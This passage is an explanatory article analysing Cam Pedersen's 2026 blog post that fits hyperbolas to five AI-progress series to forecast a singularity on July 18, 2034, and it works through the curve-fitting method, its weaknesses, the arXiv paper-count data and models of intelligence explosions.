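# Cam Pedersen's forecast of a singularity on July 18, 2034

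## What did Cam Pedersen predict, and how seriously did he mean it?

In February 2026 the engineer Cam Pedersen published a blog post, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, which predicted that the "singularity" would occur on Tuesday, July 18, 2034. The word usually refers to the hypothetical moment when progress in artificial intelligence escapes human control, but Pedersen uses it for a breakdown in how people cope with AI, largely regardless of how intelligent the machines are by then. He calculated the date by fitting a hyperbola, a curve that climbs to infinity on a finite date, to each of five measures of AI progress. The post includes a countdown to the predicted date.

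Hacker News Reader's *Best @ 2026-02-12 06:01:13 (UTC)* (2026), a machine-written digest of popular links, gives the time of the predicted singularity as 02:52:52.170 UTC, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2030 to 2041. Pedersen states the moment to a thousandth of a second but is unsure of it by about a decade, which is one of the better jokes in the post. It will still be 7:52 p.m. on Monday in San Francisco, where Pedersen sets his opening scene. At every dinner party there, someone says the singularity is coming, someone else says it's hype, and "nobody has a number".

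Pedersen calls himself an "Engineer and optimist" on his home page. His personal blog covers software, robots, startups and computer-aided design (CAD), the drawing of physical parts on a computer. He is building a CAD program called vcad. He mentions that he dropped out of college. Much of the blog mixes technical work with jokes. He named one project "cad0: A (shitty) Text-to-CAD Model", and he opened a post on physics by admitting that he did not know what a Plücker transform was. When he put vcad on Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers, it reached the front page and commenters mocked the way it handled geometry. He followed up with a post called "Building a CAD Kernel in One Night". He published the singularity post a little later.

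### Three meanings of one word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a formula stops giving a finite value. For example, 1 divided by *x* is 10 at *x* = 0.1 and 1,000 at *x* = 0.001, but it has no value at *x* = 0. Nothing dramatic has to happen in the world at such a point.

The technological singularity is a hypothetical time when technological progress drives further progress so fast that people can no longer predict or control it. The encyclopedia article *Technological singularity* traces the first technological use of the word to the mathematician John von Neumann. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam reported a conversation with him about accelerating progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. I. J. Good later described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine able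 to improve its own design produces a better machine, which improves itself faster still, until the result far surpasses any human mind. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that predicting what an agent will do requires being at least as smart as it is, so once smarter-than-human agents exist, people can no longer foresee where technology is going.

A technological singularity doesn't require any quantity to become infinite, and fitting a curve with a mathematical singularity doesn't necessarily teach us anything about superintelligent machines. Pedersen starts from the mathematical sense, wanting a curve that reaches infinity on a date, which an exponential (growth by a constant percentage) never does. He justifies the choice with a loop much like Good's, in which better AI makes better research tools, which make better AI.

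By the end of the post he is using "singularity" in a third sense, his own, which he calls the social singularity. It is the point at which surprises from AI arrive faster than people and institutions can process them. He writes, "It's when humans lose the ability to make coherent collective decisions about machines." This could happen without superintelligence, if people were confused enough about quite ordinary machines.

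### Five series, one date

Pedersen chose his five measures for what he calls their "anthropic significance", and explains that he means the Greek word for human and not the AI company Anthropic, although the company's models turn up in the data a good deal. The five are:

- MMLU scores: results on Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that he describes as "the SAT for language models".
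- Tokens per dollar: how much text a model will handle for a dollar, where a token is a word or a piece of one.
- Frontier release intervals: the time between one leading model and the next, inverted so that shorter gaps count as progress.
- arXiv "emergent" papers: the number of AI papers about emergence over the previous twelve months on arXiv, a public server where researchers post their work. Emergent behaviour is behaviour that appears in a model although nobody deliberately built it in.
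- Copilot code share: the fraction of code that AI writes, from figures for GitHub's programming assistant Copilot.

Pedersen fitted five trends, but only the count of papers sets the 2034 date, though people who retell the post often say all five point to it. For each series, he looked for a date at which the hyperbola fitted better than it did with dates on either side. He found one only for the paper count. The fit for the other four kept improving as he moved the date further into the future, which happens when a straight line fits the data best.

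He then dropped each series in turn to see whether the date changed. Without the paper count, the date moved to the edge of the range he was searching. Dropping any of the others did not change it. The Copilot series, which he describes as "along for the ride," could not have changed the date anyway, because it has only two data points and a hyperbola of the kind he used can fit any two points perfectly.

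Pedersen says openly in the body of the post that "arXiv is doing all the work", and repeats the point at the head of his caveats, where he describes the result as "the date when AI emergence research goes vertical". That is a much smaller claim than the title makes. He defends the result as more honest than averaging five measures into a date that none of them supports. He is right on that narrow point, but his forecast about civilisation still rests on a count of research papers.

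### How much of it is a joke

The countdown is a joke, and Pedersen says so almost at once: "I am aware this is unhinged." He calls his procedure straightforward, "which should concern you", and ends his discussion of the method by saying he sees "no reason to let epistemological humility interfere with a perfectly good timer". He attributes the MMLU fit's low score to a "leptokurtic compression artifact", which sounds like a parody of a methods section and means only that the models have few questions left to get wrong. He also includes cartoons, one of which shows Wile E. Coyote going over a cliff.

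The joke is fairly clearly aimed at the many people in technology who talk as if you could read the date of the singularity off a chart. Pedersen does the same but shows his working, so anyone can see how little supports the date. He warns that the best shared date for all five series is infinity, and that a "singularity date" found this way is just the point where you stopped searching. The warning suggests that he wasn't only trying to scare people.

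Pedersen's tone becomes more serious when he turns to society. He still uses cartoons, including the dog in the burning room, but he now cites figures as he covers layoffs, stalled regulation, the concentration of the stock market, therapists' reports of anxious patients, weak research practice and a political backlash. He says all of this is already happening in 2026. He makes a real argument about layoffs: companies are cutting jobs because of what they expect AI to do, so a curve can cause damage just by looking as though it will go vertical. That argument doesn't depend on the countdown, and nothing in his wording suggests he is joking.

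Pedersen offers several accounts of what happens on July 18, 2034. In the first, the fitted trend can no longer continue, and either something qualitatively new begins or the growth levels off and "the hyperbola was wrong". This follows from the mathematics but is not very informative, since most growth levels off eventually. He then asks what happens to us if the date marks the point at which surprises exceed people's capacity to handle them. A few paragraphs later, he drops the "if" and says that collective decision-making fails on that date, but he gives no argument for the change. The number of papers could rise steeply in a society that was coping well, and collective decision-making could also fail while researchers wrote about something else.

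Pedersen partly recognizes this. In his caveats, he says it is unsettled whether researchers' excitement leads or lags events, and he calls that question "the crux of whether this means anything". He doesn't seem to believe the forecast is accurate to the millisecond, and probably not to the day. He does believe that attention to AI is growing faster than AI itself and that institutions are already failing to keep up. Whether those two beliefs are right doesn't depend on the date he predicted.

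### The correction

The post needed a correction almost immediately. On February 11, Pedersen reported that a reader, Connor Shepherd, had found three wrong MMLU scores in the data. Pedersen had listed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 88.7%, which was the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o one row away, instead of 88.3%. He had also listed OpenAI's o1 at 90.8%, the score of its preview version, instead of 91.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 89.6% instead of 90.8%.

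Pedersen fixed the numbers, ran the fit again and got the same date, "to the millisecond." He compared the exercise to correcting a typo in the passenger list of a plane that has already landed, and said he regretted the errors but not the countdown.

The date stayed the same after the correction because MMLU scores have no influence on it, so the unchanged date isn't evidence that the forecast is robust. Pedersen could have replaced the scores with unrelated data and got the same date, provided that data didn't curve towards a date of its own. A mistake in the paper counts could change the date, but the correction didn't test those.

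### How readers took it

The post spread quickly on Hacker News. It was the lead story in Hacker News Recap's *February 10th, 2026* (2026), an episode of an AI-generated podcast about the day's top posts. By the morning of February 12 it ranked first of thirty links in the Hacker News Reader digest, with 1,331 points (upvotes) and 730 comments. Two or three days later, a list of one user's favourite links, Hacker News' *tianqi's favorites*, showed 1,370 points and 748 comments, so most of the discussion took place within about two days.

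According to Hacker News Reader, commenters enjoyed the forecast's "unhinged" spirit and disagreed about whether the mathematics meant anything. The main technical complaint was that real-world growth usually follows an S-curve, which speeds up and then flattens as it meets some limit, and that you can't reliably locate a point of infinity from data gathered before the flattening starts. Pedersen had already conceded the first part in his caveats, which say that the curve will bend, possibly because the hype saturates. The second part is more damaging because it challenges the date itself, which he computed as though the curve would never bend, and his caveats don't fix that.

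Other commenters thought the mathematics was beside the point. They argued that beliefs about AI can outweigh the facts, and that beliefs about other people's beliefs can lock everyone into a course few of them would have chosen. Some compared the AI boom to a Keynesian beauty contest, the economist John Maynard Keynes's picture of a stock market in which investors try to guess what other investors will favour instead of asking what a company is worth. This argument is close to Pedersen's own point about layoffs, but it is awkward support for him, because if talk of a singularity can do harm through belief alone, a popular countdown to one adds a little to that harm.

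Other readers said the prose read like "slop", the usual word for low-quality chatbot text. The post exists in two versions. In what seems to be the earlier one, Pedersen wrote, "The labor market isn't adjusting. It's snapping." In the other, he joined these two sentences and reworded many similar pairs, but didn't change the claims.

Retellings of the post tended to leave out the joke. A newsletter from TinyFish described it as "a mathematical analysis of AI progress" and said the arXiv papers did "most of the work", where Pedersen had written "all". The aggregator FeedBagel gave the post a sober new title, *Analyzing AI Progress Metrics to Predict the Technological Singularity*, and credited it to "ecto", the account that had submitted the link to Hacker News. Its summary described a data-driven calculation from five measures without mentioning that four of them had no effect, although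 FeedBagel did reprint Pedersen's opening gag about the singularity being "just humans freaking out".

One reader, in published notes also titled *The Singularity Will Occur on a Tuesday*, is more careful on this point and reports that only the paper count is hyperbolic. But the notes open with the claim that the technological singularity "is already here", and a diagram in them puts media panic, labour anxiety and institutional failure under the label "Hyperbolic". Pedersen fitted no curve to any of those. He did encourage the mistake, though, by going from a rising count of papers about emergence to the statement that "humans are freaking out" at an accelerating rate, as if the people who write those papers represented everyone else.

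## Why does a hyperbola reach infinity on a date when an exponential never does?

Pedersen chose a hyperbola over an exponential because he wanted a date. An exponential takes the same time for every doubling, so it would take forever to reach infinity. On a hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes four years, the next takes two, then one, then six months. Any number of these doublings fits within eight years, so the curve passes every finite number before the eight years are over.

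### One equation behind both curves

Economists often describe growth that feeds on itself with the equation dA/dt = kAʳ. Here *A* is the size of whatever is growing, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, *k* is a positive constant, and the exponent *r* sets how strongly size feeds back into speed. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, kAʳ⁻¹, which behaves differently depending on *r*:

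- If *r* = 1, the rate is *k* at every size. The solution is the exponential A₀eᵏᵗ, where A₀ is the starting size.
- If *r* is below 1, the rate falls as *A* grows, and each doubling takes longer than the last. With *r* = ½ the quantity grows like the square of time, and with *r* = 0 it grows in a straight line.
- If *r* is above 1, the rate rises as *A* grows. Each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed factor, so all of them fit into a finite time.

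In the last case, rearranging the equation and integrating it gives 1/Aʳ⁻¹ = 1/A₀ʳ⁻¹ − (r − 1)kt. The right-hand side starts above zero and falls at a constant rate, so it reaches zero at t = 1/((r − 1)kA₀ʳ⁻¹), which is when *A* becomes infinite. Mathematicians call such a point a pole.

Pedersen's formula is x(t) = k/(t_s − t) + c, where t_s is the date of the pole, *c* is a baseline and *k* sets the scale. In this formula, *x* grows at a rate of k/(t_s − t)², which equals (x − c)²/k. So he is assuming *r* = 2 for the amount above the baseline, which means that when this amount doubles, it grows four times as fast.

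That is a strong assumption, and he doesn't argue for it. He appeals to "positive feedback with supralinear dynamics", which would only imply that *r* is above 1.

### A check with pencil and paper

Suppose a count is 12 in year 0, then 15, 20, 30 and 60 in the next four years. These numbers equal 60/(5 − t), where t is the year. The table compares them with an exponential that also rises from 12 to 15 in the first year and keeps growing by 25% a year.

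| Year | Hyperbola | 1 ÷ hyperbola | Exponential | 1 ÷ exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.083 | 12 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 15 | 0.067 | 15 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.050 | 18.8 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.033 | 23.4 | 0.043 |
| 4 | 60 | 0.017 | 29.3 | 0.034 |
| 5 | no value | 0 | 36.6 | 0.027 |

The hyperbola's reciprocals drop by one sixtieth every year and reach zero in year 5, while the exponential's drop by a smaller amount each year and never reach zero. One way to check for hyperbolic growth is to plot one divided by the data and see whether the points lie on a straight line. Extending that line to zero gives the date when the hyperbola reaches infinity.

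Physicists routinely use such plots. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) plots the reciprocal of world population over time. The reciprocal fell in an almost straight line for two centuries, then bent away from zero after 2000.

The check in this form works only for *r* = 2 with no baseline, and the exponent matters a great deal for the date. Take curves that all start at 12 and all reach 60 in year 4, but with different values of *r*:

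| Exponent *r* | Value in year 2 | Pole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.8 | never |
| 1.5 | 22.9 | year 7.2 |
| 2 | 20.0 | year 5 |
| 3 | 16.6 | year 4.2 |

You could identify the curve from the value in the middle if the data were clean. Noise might make that impossible, and then the predicted date depends largely on the choice of exponent.

The reciprocals fall in a straight line only if you first subtract the right baseline, which you normally don't know. If you add 100 to every number in the first example, the reciprocals follow a curve instead, although the pole is still in year 5. Pedersen estimates the baseline as part of the fit, which is reasonable but lets the hyperbola match a wide range of data.

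The recent growth of arXiv shows how easily a hyperbola with a baseline fits data. Gault (2026), in a news report for 404 Media, gives the server's total submissions for three Septembers: 9,869 in 2016, 20,569 in 2024 and 40,363 in 2026. The first doubling took about eight years and the second about two, so growth was faster than exponential. But the reciprocals don't lie on one line. A line through the first two reaches zero in early 2032, and a line through the last two reaches it in October 2028. With a baseline added, a single hyperbola passes exactly through all three counts and has its pole in April 2028. Some hyperbola of this kind would fit any three rising points that curve upwards, so the exact fit is no evidence of a pole.

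### Growth can outrun every exponential and still have no pole

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that a series' percentage growth can keep rising without the series ever reaching infinity. The paper, which the research group Forethought published in August 2026, is about AI systems that help to build their successors.

Ord replaces kAʳ with any function f(A) of the current size. Growing by a small step at size *A* takes a time proportional to 1/f(A), and adding up these times from the starting size upwards gives the time needed to reach infinity. However steep the curve looks, it has a pole exactly when that total is finite.

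The equation dA/dt = A log A describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Its proportional growth rate, log A, rises without limit, so the curve eventually overtakes every exponential. But its successive doubling times add up to an infinite total, so A is finite on every date. The solution is a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. Starting from 10, A reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and a 21-digit number after three.

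Ord thinks such an equation could describe something real. Suppose *A* is the number of AI researchers at work, and each researcher's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of *A*. Their combined output is then proportional to *A* log *A*. Ord later found that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had preferred this form in 2003 because it avoids a vertical asymptote. Although Kurzweil did more than almost anyone to popularise the technological singularity, he doubted the mathematical one because he couldn't see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge.

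A log A falls in a narrow range between exponentials and hyperbolas, and Ord concedes that it might have been a footnote. The range becomes much wider once you account for the time feedback takes. The equations above treat growth as continuous, as if every improvement immediately helped to produce the next. Real AI development happens in rounds, in which people and machines design a model, train it and then use it to work on another. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

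A quantity that starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate equal to the square of its current size reaches infinity after one unit of time. If the square is instead added once per unit of time, the quantity goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. It never reaches infinity, because only finitely many rounds of fixed length fit before any date, and each one adds a finite amount.

To reach infinity on a date, the rounds of improvement must get shorter quickly enough that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. Rounds lasting 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on do this, but rounds lasting 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on don't, because their total grows slowly but without limit. If the rounds do shrink fast enough, the size of each improvement hardly matters, and even adding 1 every time is enough to reach infinity.

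Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, described a loop of this kind in 1985. In his example, AIs that do research run on computer chips and design faster ones. Every time they double the speed of the chips, they double their own speed and halve the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the infinite series of doublings takes four years.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* estimates that a loop takes decades if it involves a new way of printing chips, months if it involves better training of a model, and seconds if it involves changes to the software around the model. The fastest loops affect only a small part of the system and probably run out of gains soon. A chip factory can't retool in a microsecond, and Ord expects every loop to hit a minimum length. Growth is then likely to start as a slow exponential set by human researchers, accelerate as AI shortens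 the loops, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally plateau.

Pedersen looks for a series with "genuine curvature" and treats that curvature as a sign of a pole. Ord shows that no finite stretch of data can establish a pole unless you already know the form of the equation. If monthly growth is 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, the total stays finite at every date, even though the first few months look hyperbolic.

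### The loop is about machines and the series is about papers

According to the philosophy paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a singularity claim must include a quantity, a prediction that its growth will accelerate, and a prediction that this acceleration will lead to a break in human history. In that paper, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents.

Pedersen's proposed mechanism and his evidence concern different quantities. The mechanism is a loop of better AI and better research tools, which concerns what machines can do. If it works as he describes, his measures of capability and cost should show a pole. Only the count of papers about emergence shows one, and the loop gives no particular reason to expect it there. This is probably the weakest part of the forecast, because without a mechanism the hyperbola is only a curve that happened to fit the data.

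Papers must generate more papers to some extent, since a paper about a surprising behaviour prompts replies and draws in people who want to study it. But if each paper leads to a fixed number of further papers, *r* is 1 and the growth is exponential. For a hyperbola, the number of new papers each one prompts has to keep rising without limit as the total grows.

The total number of papers is the number of authors multiplied by their average output, so the total could reach infinity only if at least one of the two did. In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured both factors for computer science papers on arXiv. Splitting the credit for each paper equally among its authors, they attributed 98.9% of the growth between 2022 and 2025 to an increase in the number of authors. They attributed the other 1.1% to higher average output, which AI writing and coding tools might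 be expected to raise. When they credited only the first author of each paper, output's share rose to 8.9%.

Li and colleagues found that people who published in both 2021 and 2025 raised their output by 41%. Newcomers, who made up about two-thirds of the 2025 authors, each produced roughly a third as much and pulled average output per author back down. AI tools may well have helped the established authors, and may have helped some newcomers to publish at all, but the study doesn't isolate their effect. It does show that growth has depended on recruitment. About three-quarters of the people who first posted a computer science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, and the supply of researchers who can move over in this way is large but finite.

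The best argument for a runaway count is that AI will write papers with hardly any human effort, so the number of authors will stop mattering. Something like this has begun. arXiv blames AI tools for a flood of thin papers, and for more "salami" papers, in which researchers split one study into several. But the count will run away only if the extra papers make AI better, and papers like these are unlikely to. For the most part, AI progress is increasing the number of papers, with little effect in the other direction. A count driven that way follows AI's progress, which Pedersen himself reads as steady.

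arXiv still relies on volunteer moderators to check submissions, and since October 1, 2026 it has limited each researcher to two a month. Rejected papers count toward the limit because they also take up moderators' time, 闻乐 (2026) reports for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Submissions in arXiv's artificial intelligence category had grown more than sixfold in two years, while those in its other categories had roughly doubled.

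The limit didn't immediately stop the growth. arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge by, but the result makes sense if most of the growth comes from more authors, since the rule restricts only how much each one submits. With each author limited to 24 submissions a year, though, the count can go to infinity only if the number of people submitting does.

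The flood of bad papers also lengthens the time between rounds of the loop, which would have to shrink towards zero for the curve to reach infinity on a date. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that good papers can now wait days or weeks because moderators are busy with bad ones.

Conferences face the same problem on a larger scale. NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, received 30,709 submissions in 2026, 42% more than in 2025. Growth had averaged about 24% a year since 2021, so here too the growth rate is rising. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) estimates that reviewing the 2026 submissions took 184,000 expert hours, at three reviewers per paper and two hours per review. If submissions followed a hyperbola, the review hours would go to infinity on the same day as the submissions. The *Rejoinder*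 (2026) to a discussion of reviewing at ICML, another large conference, also finds that the supply of qualified reviewers can't keep pace.

Organisers could ease this limit. Arbuzov and colleagues propose that every submission come with its own reviewer, so that reviewing capacity grows in proportion to the number of papers. That would be enough to sustain exponential growth, but nothing in the scheme would make the number of papers reach infinity on a particular date.

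### What a pole means to the people who model one

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a modelled quantity to become infinite. Modellers take the pole as a sign that the equation must stop describing the world before that date, when a limit it leaves out becomes important. Physicists treat infinities in their models in much the same way. A hyperbola can still be useful before it breaks down, if it predicts the data better than equally simple curves and explains why growth is speeding up.

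Some measures are exceptions and can go to infinity without anything strange happening. Ord's example is the average time between a system's mistakes, which becomes infinite when its accuracy reaches 100%. The same could be true of the length of task an AI system can complete. It isn't true of a count of papers, since infinitely many papers would need infinitely many files.

Pedersen also expects his curve to fail, but he expects the failure at the pole, and it has to come earlier. In the example above, 60/(5 − t) reaches 600 at year 4.9, so if the quantity can't exceed 600, the formula has failed by then.

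The same arithmetic applies to Pedersen's own date. On a hyperbola, the amount above the baseline doubles each time the remaining wait halves. Counting from the week he published, it should double by about the end of April 2030 and double again by June 2032. By July 15, 2034, three days before the end, it should be roughly a thousand times its starting level. Nearly all the growth comes in the last few months, where the formula is least believable, while the first four years require little more than brisk growth. The curve must go wrong by July 18, 2034, but the formula can't be used to predict when that will happen or what will replace it.

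AI progress could be fast and dangerous even without a pole. Ord points out that if automated research ran ten times faster, with no change in the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

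## How do five data series become one date?

Pedersen first looked for one pole that would fit all five series, then for a separate pole in each. He used the same prepared data and curve-fitting method for both searches.

### Putting the series on one scale

The raw numbers are in different units, so Pedersen rescales each series to run from 0 to 1. The usual way is to subtract the lowest value and divide by the difference between the highest and the lowest. The counts in the earlier example, 12, 15, 20, 30 and 60 in years 0 to 4, become 0, 0.06, 0.17, 0.38 and 1. A hyperbola fits the new numbers exactly as well as the old ones and still has its pole in year 5, because rescaling changes only the scale *k* and the baseline *c*.

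Taking logarithms, by contrast, changes the shape of the data. Pedersen does this to tokens per dollar because the values span five orders of magnitude. Without the logs, Google's Gemini Flash, at 2.5 million tokens per dollar, would sit at 1 and nearly everything else would be close to 0. That is a sensible reason, but logs turn growth by a constant percentage into a straight line, which has no pole, whatever the raw numbers would have shown. They also distort a true hyperbola. Taking logs of the example series moves the best-fitting pole from year 5 to a little after year 7.

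The release intervals have to be inverted so that faster releases count as progress. Pedersen writes only that he inverted them ("shorter = better"), which could mean subtracting each interval from the longest one or dividing 1 by each interval. If the typical gap between leading models is 5 months in year 0, then 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the next four years, subtracting gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, a straight line. Dividing gives 0.2, 0.25, 0.33, 0.5 and 1 releases per month, which is the example hyperbola on a smaller scale, with its pole in year 5.

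The choice between dividing and subtracting can decide whether there is a date at all. Kurzweil had charted the waiting times between milestones in the history of life and technology, and called the pattern exponential. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, divided one year by each waiting time, a step he credits to the physicist Alexander Panov. The resulting rates followed a hyperbola almost perfectly, with a pole in 2029. If he had subtracted the waiting times instead, the same milestones would have fallen very close to a straight line, with no pole.

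Pedersen doesn't take logs or reciprocals of the paper count, so the 2034 date doesn't depend on these transformations. But they could have kept tokens per dollar or the release intervals from producing their own dates.

### Trying one date at a time

Pedersen's formula, k/(t_s − t) + c, has three unknowns. The pole t_s is the awkward one because it sits in the denominator, so he tries many values for it and solves for the other two each time:

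1. Choose a candidate pole later than the last data point.
2. For each data point, calculate u = 1/(t_s − t). The formula is now ku + c, a straight line in *u*.
3. Find the *k* and *c* that bring this line closest to the data.
4. Record how good the fit is, then move the pole and start again.

"Closest" here means the smallest residual sum of squares (RSS), which is the sum of the squared gaps between the data points and the curve. Squaring stops positive and negative gaps from cancelling, and makes one large gap count for more than several small ones. Ordinary least squares minimises this sum, and for a straight line it has an exact solution. If ū and ȳ are the averages of *u* and of the data *y*, then k = Σ(u − ū)(y − ȳ)/Σ(u − ū)² and c = ȳ − kū.

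RSS depends on the units, so Pedersen also uses R², the fraction by which the curve reduces the RSS compared with predicting the series' average every time. R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a curve that does no better than the average.

Take the example series and try a pole in year 6, one year too late. The values of *u* are 1/6, 1/5, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2, and least squares gives *k* = 144.9 and *c* = −14.6. The curve then passes through 9.5, 14.4, 21.6, 33.7 and 57.8, where the data are 12, 15, 20, 30 and 60. The squared gaps add up to 27.3. Predicting the average of 27.4 every time would give 1,515.2, so R² is 1 − 27.3/1,515.2, or 0.982. Other candidate poles give the following results:

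| Candidate pole | *k* | *c* | RSS | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 4.5 | 26.2 | 8.7 | 24.3 | 0.984 |
| Year 5 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Year 6 | 144.9 | −14.6 | 27.3 | 0.982 |
| Year 10 | 703.8 | −63.5 | 134.4 | 0.911 |
| Year 100 | 107,131 | −1,066 | 269.8 | 0.822 |
| None (straight line) | – | – | 283.1 | 0.813 |

R² rises to a peak at the true pole and then declines towards the value for a straight line. Even the very wrong dates score above 0.8, because any rising curve reproduces much of the variation in a rising series. The location of the peak identifies the pole.

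Researchers who study stock-market bubbles use much the same procedure. In *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model*, Filimonov and Sornette (2011) fix a possible end date for the bubble, find the best values for everything else, record the misfit and move to the next date. Their formula has seven unknowns, including some for oscillations in the price, so they have to search for the best values at each date. Pedersen's formula has a single exact solution for each date, so his computer can't settle on a second-best one.

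Filimonov and Sornette warn that fitting their formula will "always yield some result", so getting a result is no reason to trust it. They discard fits whose other values fall outside the ranges seen in past bubbles. Pedersen needed a filter of his own because his first attempt produced a meaningless result.

### Why the five series have no shared date

In that first attempt, Pedersen gave each series its own *k* and *c* but made all five share a pole. He added up the RSS of the five fits and looked for the date with the smallest total. The total kept shrinking as he moved the pole later, so the search never produced a date.

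He explains that a distant hyperbola "degenerates into a line", and that lines fit noisy data well enough. In the table, the curve with its pole in year 100 has an enormous *k* and a large negative *c* that cancels most of it, so the curve climbs slowly and almost steadily. It is within 0.4 of the straight line at all five data points. A search over hyperbolas therefore in effect includes straight lines, which are approximated by the hyperbolas with the most distant poles.

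This is only part of the explanation, because a shared fit doesn't have to end up there. If you rescale the example series and combine it with four perfectly straight ones, the total error is smallest with a pole in about year 16. That is a poor compromise, eleven years after the true pole, but it is a finite date. A pole that far away barely worsens the fit to the straight series and still improves the fit to the curved one.

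The best-fitting pole moves infinitely far into the future if some of the other series are slowing down. The mirror image of the example, 12, 42, 52, 57 and 60, rises fast and then flattens. When the two series are fitted together, the total RSS is 837 with the pole in year 5, 596 in year 10, 572 in year 20 and 566 for two straight lines. One of the two series is a perfect hyperbola, but the shared fit does not show this. Pedersen's data include at least one series that flattens, the MMLU scores, and he concedes that the hyperbola is "the wrong shape" for it. A compromise date may also have existed beyond the range he searched.

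Rescaling determines how much each series counts in the total, although it can't move the pole of any single series. If he had left the tokens in their raw units, their squared errors would have run to billions or more, and the other four series would have had almost no influence.

### "No peak, no signal, no vote!"

Pedersen then dropped the total and used a series to set the date only if its own R² peaked at a finite date, as it does in the table. Only the paper count qualified. A peak isn't necessarily good evidence of a real pole, because the rule compares hyperbolas only with one another and with the straight line they approach as the pole date gets later.

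Only one series produced a date, so Pedersen never had to decide what to do if two series peaked in different years, and his post contains no rule for that. He could have averaged the dates, taken the earlier one or gone back to a shared fit, and each choice would have given a different date.

After fixing the date, Pedersen draws a hyperbola through every series with its pole on that date. He calls the other four "context curves", but a reader could easily mistake five curves heading for the same date for five pieces of evidence. A high R² on one of them would also be weak evidence of a pole, because a hyperbola with its pole in year 10 fits a perfectly straight series over years 0 to 4 with an R² of 0.978, even though that series has no pole.

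The milliseconds come from the arithmetic. A thousandth of a year is almost nine hours, so a computer working to a dozen decimal places can convert any fitted date into a time of day, down to the millisecond, however rough the data. As Pedersen points out, rerunning the calculation gives the same millisecond because nothing in it is random.

### Leaving out one series at a time

When Pedersen left out each series in turn, the date changed only when he removed the paper count, which moved it to the edge of the search range. This kind of check is useful when every series affects the answer. In the shared fit of the example and its mirror image, leaving out the mirror image would bring the pole back from infinity to year 5, showing which series had moved it. Under the voting rule, the outcome was certain before he ran the check because only the paper count had a peak. Removing any other series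 couldn't change the date, and removing the paper count left nothing to set one.

A hyperbola with any pole can fit the two Copilot points exactly, because it has two adjustable numbers, *k* and *c*. If the points are in years 0 and 2, with their values rescaled to 0 and 1, a pole in year 3 fits them with *k* = 1.5 and *c* = −0.5, and a pole in year 102 fits them with *k* = 5,100 and *c* = −50. R² is 1 for every pole, so it has no peak, and the series adds nothing to a total RSS wherever the pole is.

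Pedersen acknowledges all this, but it contradicts his statement that a line fits the other four series better. At most three of them favour a line, because the Copilot series has only two points. A line and a hyperbola fit those equally well, and two points can't show whether the share of AI-written code is speeding up or slowing down.

### How sharp is the peak?

Pedersen takes his 95% confidence interval from the same scan of dates. He moves the pole earlier and later than the peak until the fit is worse than a standard statistical threshold allows, and the interval runs between those two dates. Statisticians call this a profile likelihood interval. *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast* (Filimonov, Demos and Sornette, 2016) shows that such an interval uses the same information as a list of RSS values by date. If the data have *n* points and the errors follow a bell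 curve, the likelihood of a pole date is proportional to its RSS raised to the power −n/2.

Filimonov and colleagues use the Chinese stock-market bubble of 2015 as an example. The scan produced two good dates for its end, June 18 and early July, with RSS values of 0.0604 and 0.0597. The later date was only 1.56 times as likely as the earlier one, which they consider too small a difference to choose by. A program that printed only the best date would have omitted the June date, almost three weeks earlier. Large fluctuations in the data cause similar uncertainty over longer periods. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* compares fits with poles ranging from the 2030s to the 2050s or later, and finds that the data leave the date very uncertain.

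Pedersen's scan has one broad peak. His interval runs from roughly 2030 to 2041, so the paper counts can't clearly rule out a pole four years before his date or more than six years after it. You would expect the interval to extend further on the later side, because a hyperbola changes shape quickly when its pole is close to the data and slowly when it is far away. In the table, moving the pole half a year too early worsens the fit about as much as moving it a whole year too late.

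## Does the best-fitting date show that a singularity is coming?

The best-fitting date doesn't show that a singularity is coming, because Pedersen's rule also finds dates for growth that has no singularity. A series gets a date if some hyperbola fits it better than a straight line does. An exponential curve would often fit better than a line too, as would the early part of a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling, but Pedersen fitted neither.

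### A date for a series that has none

Take the series 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in years 0 to 4. It doubles every year, so it is an ordinary exponential and stays finite on every date. Scanning it for a pole in Pedersen's way gives these results:

| Candidate pole | R² |
|---|---|
| Year 5 | 0.991 |
| Year 5.5 | 0.999 |
| Year 6 | 0.997 |
| Year 7 | 0.986 |
| None (straight line) | 0.871 |

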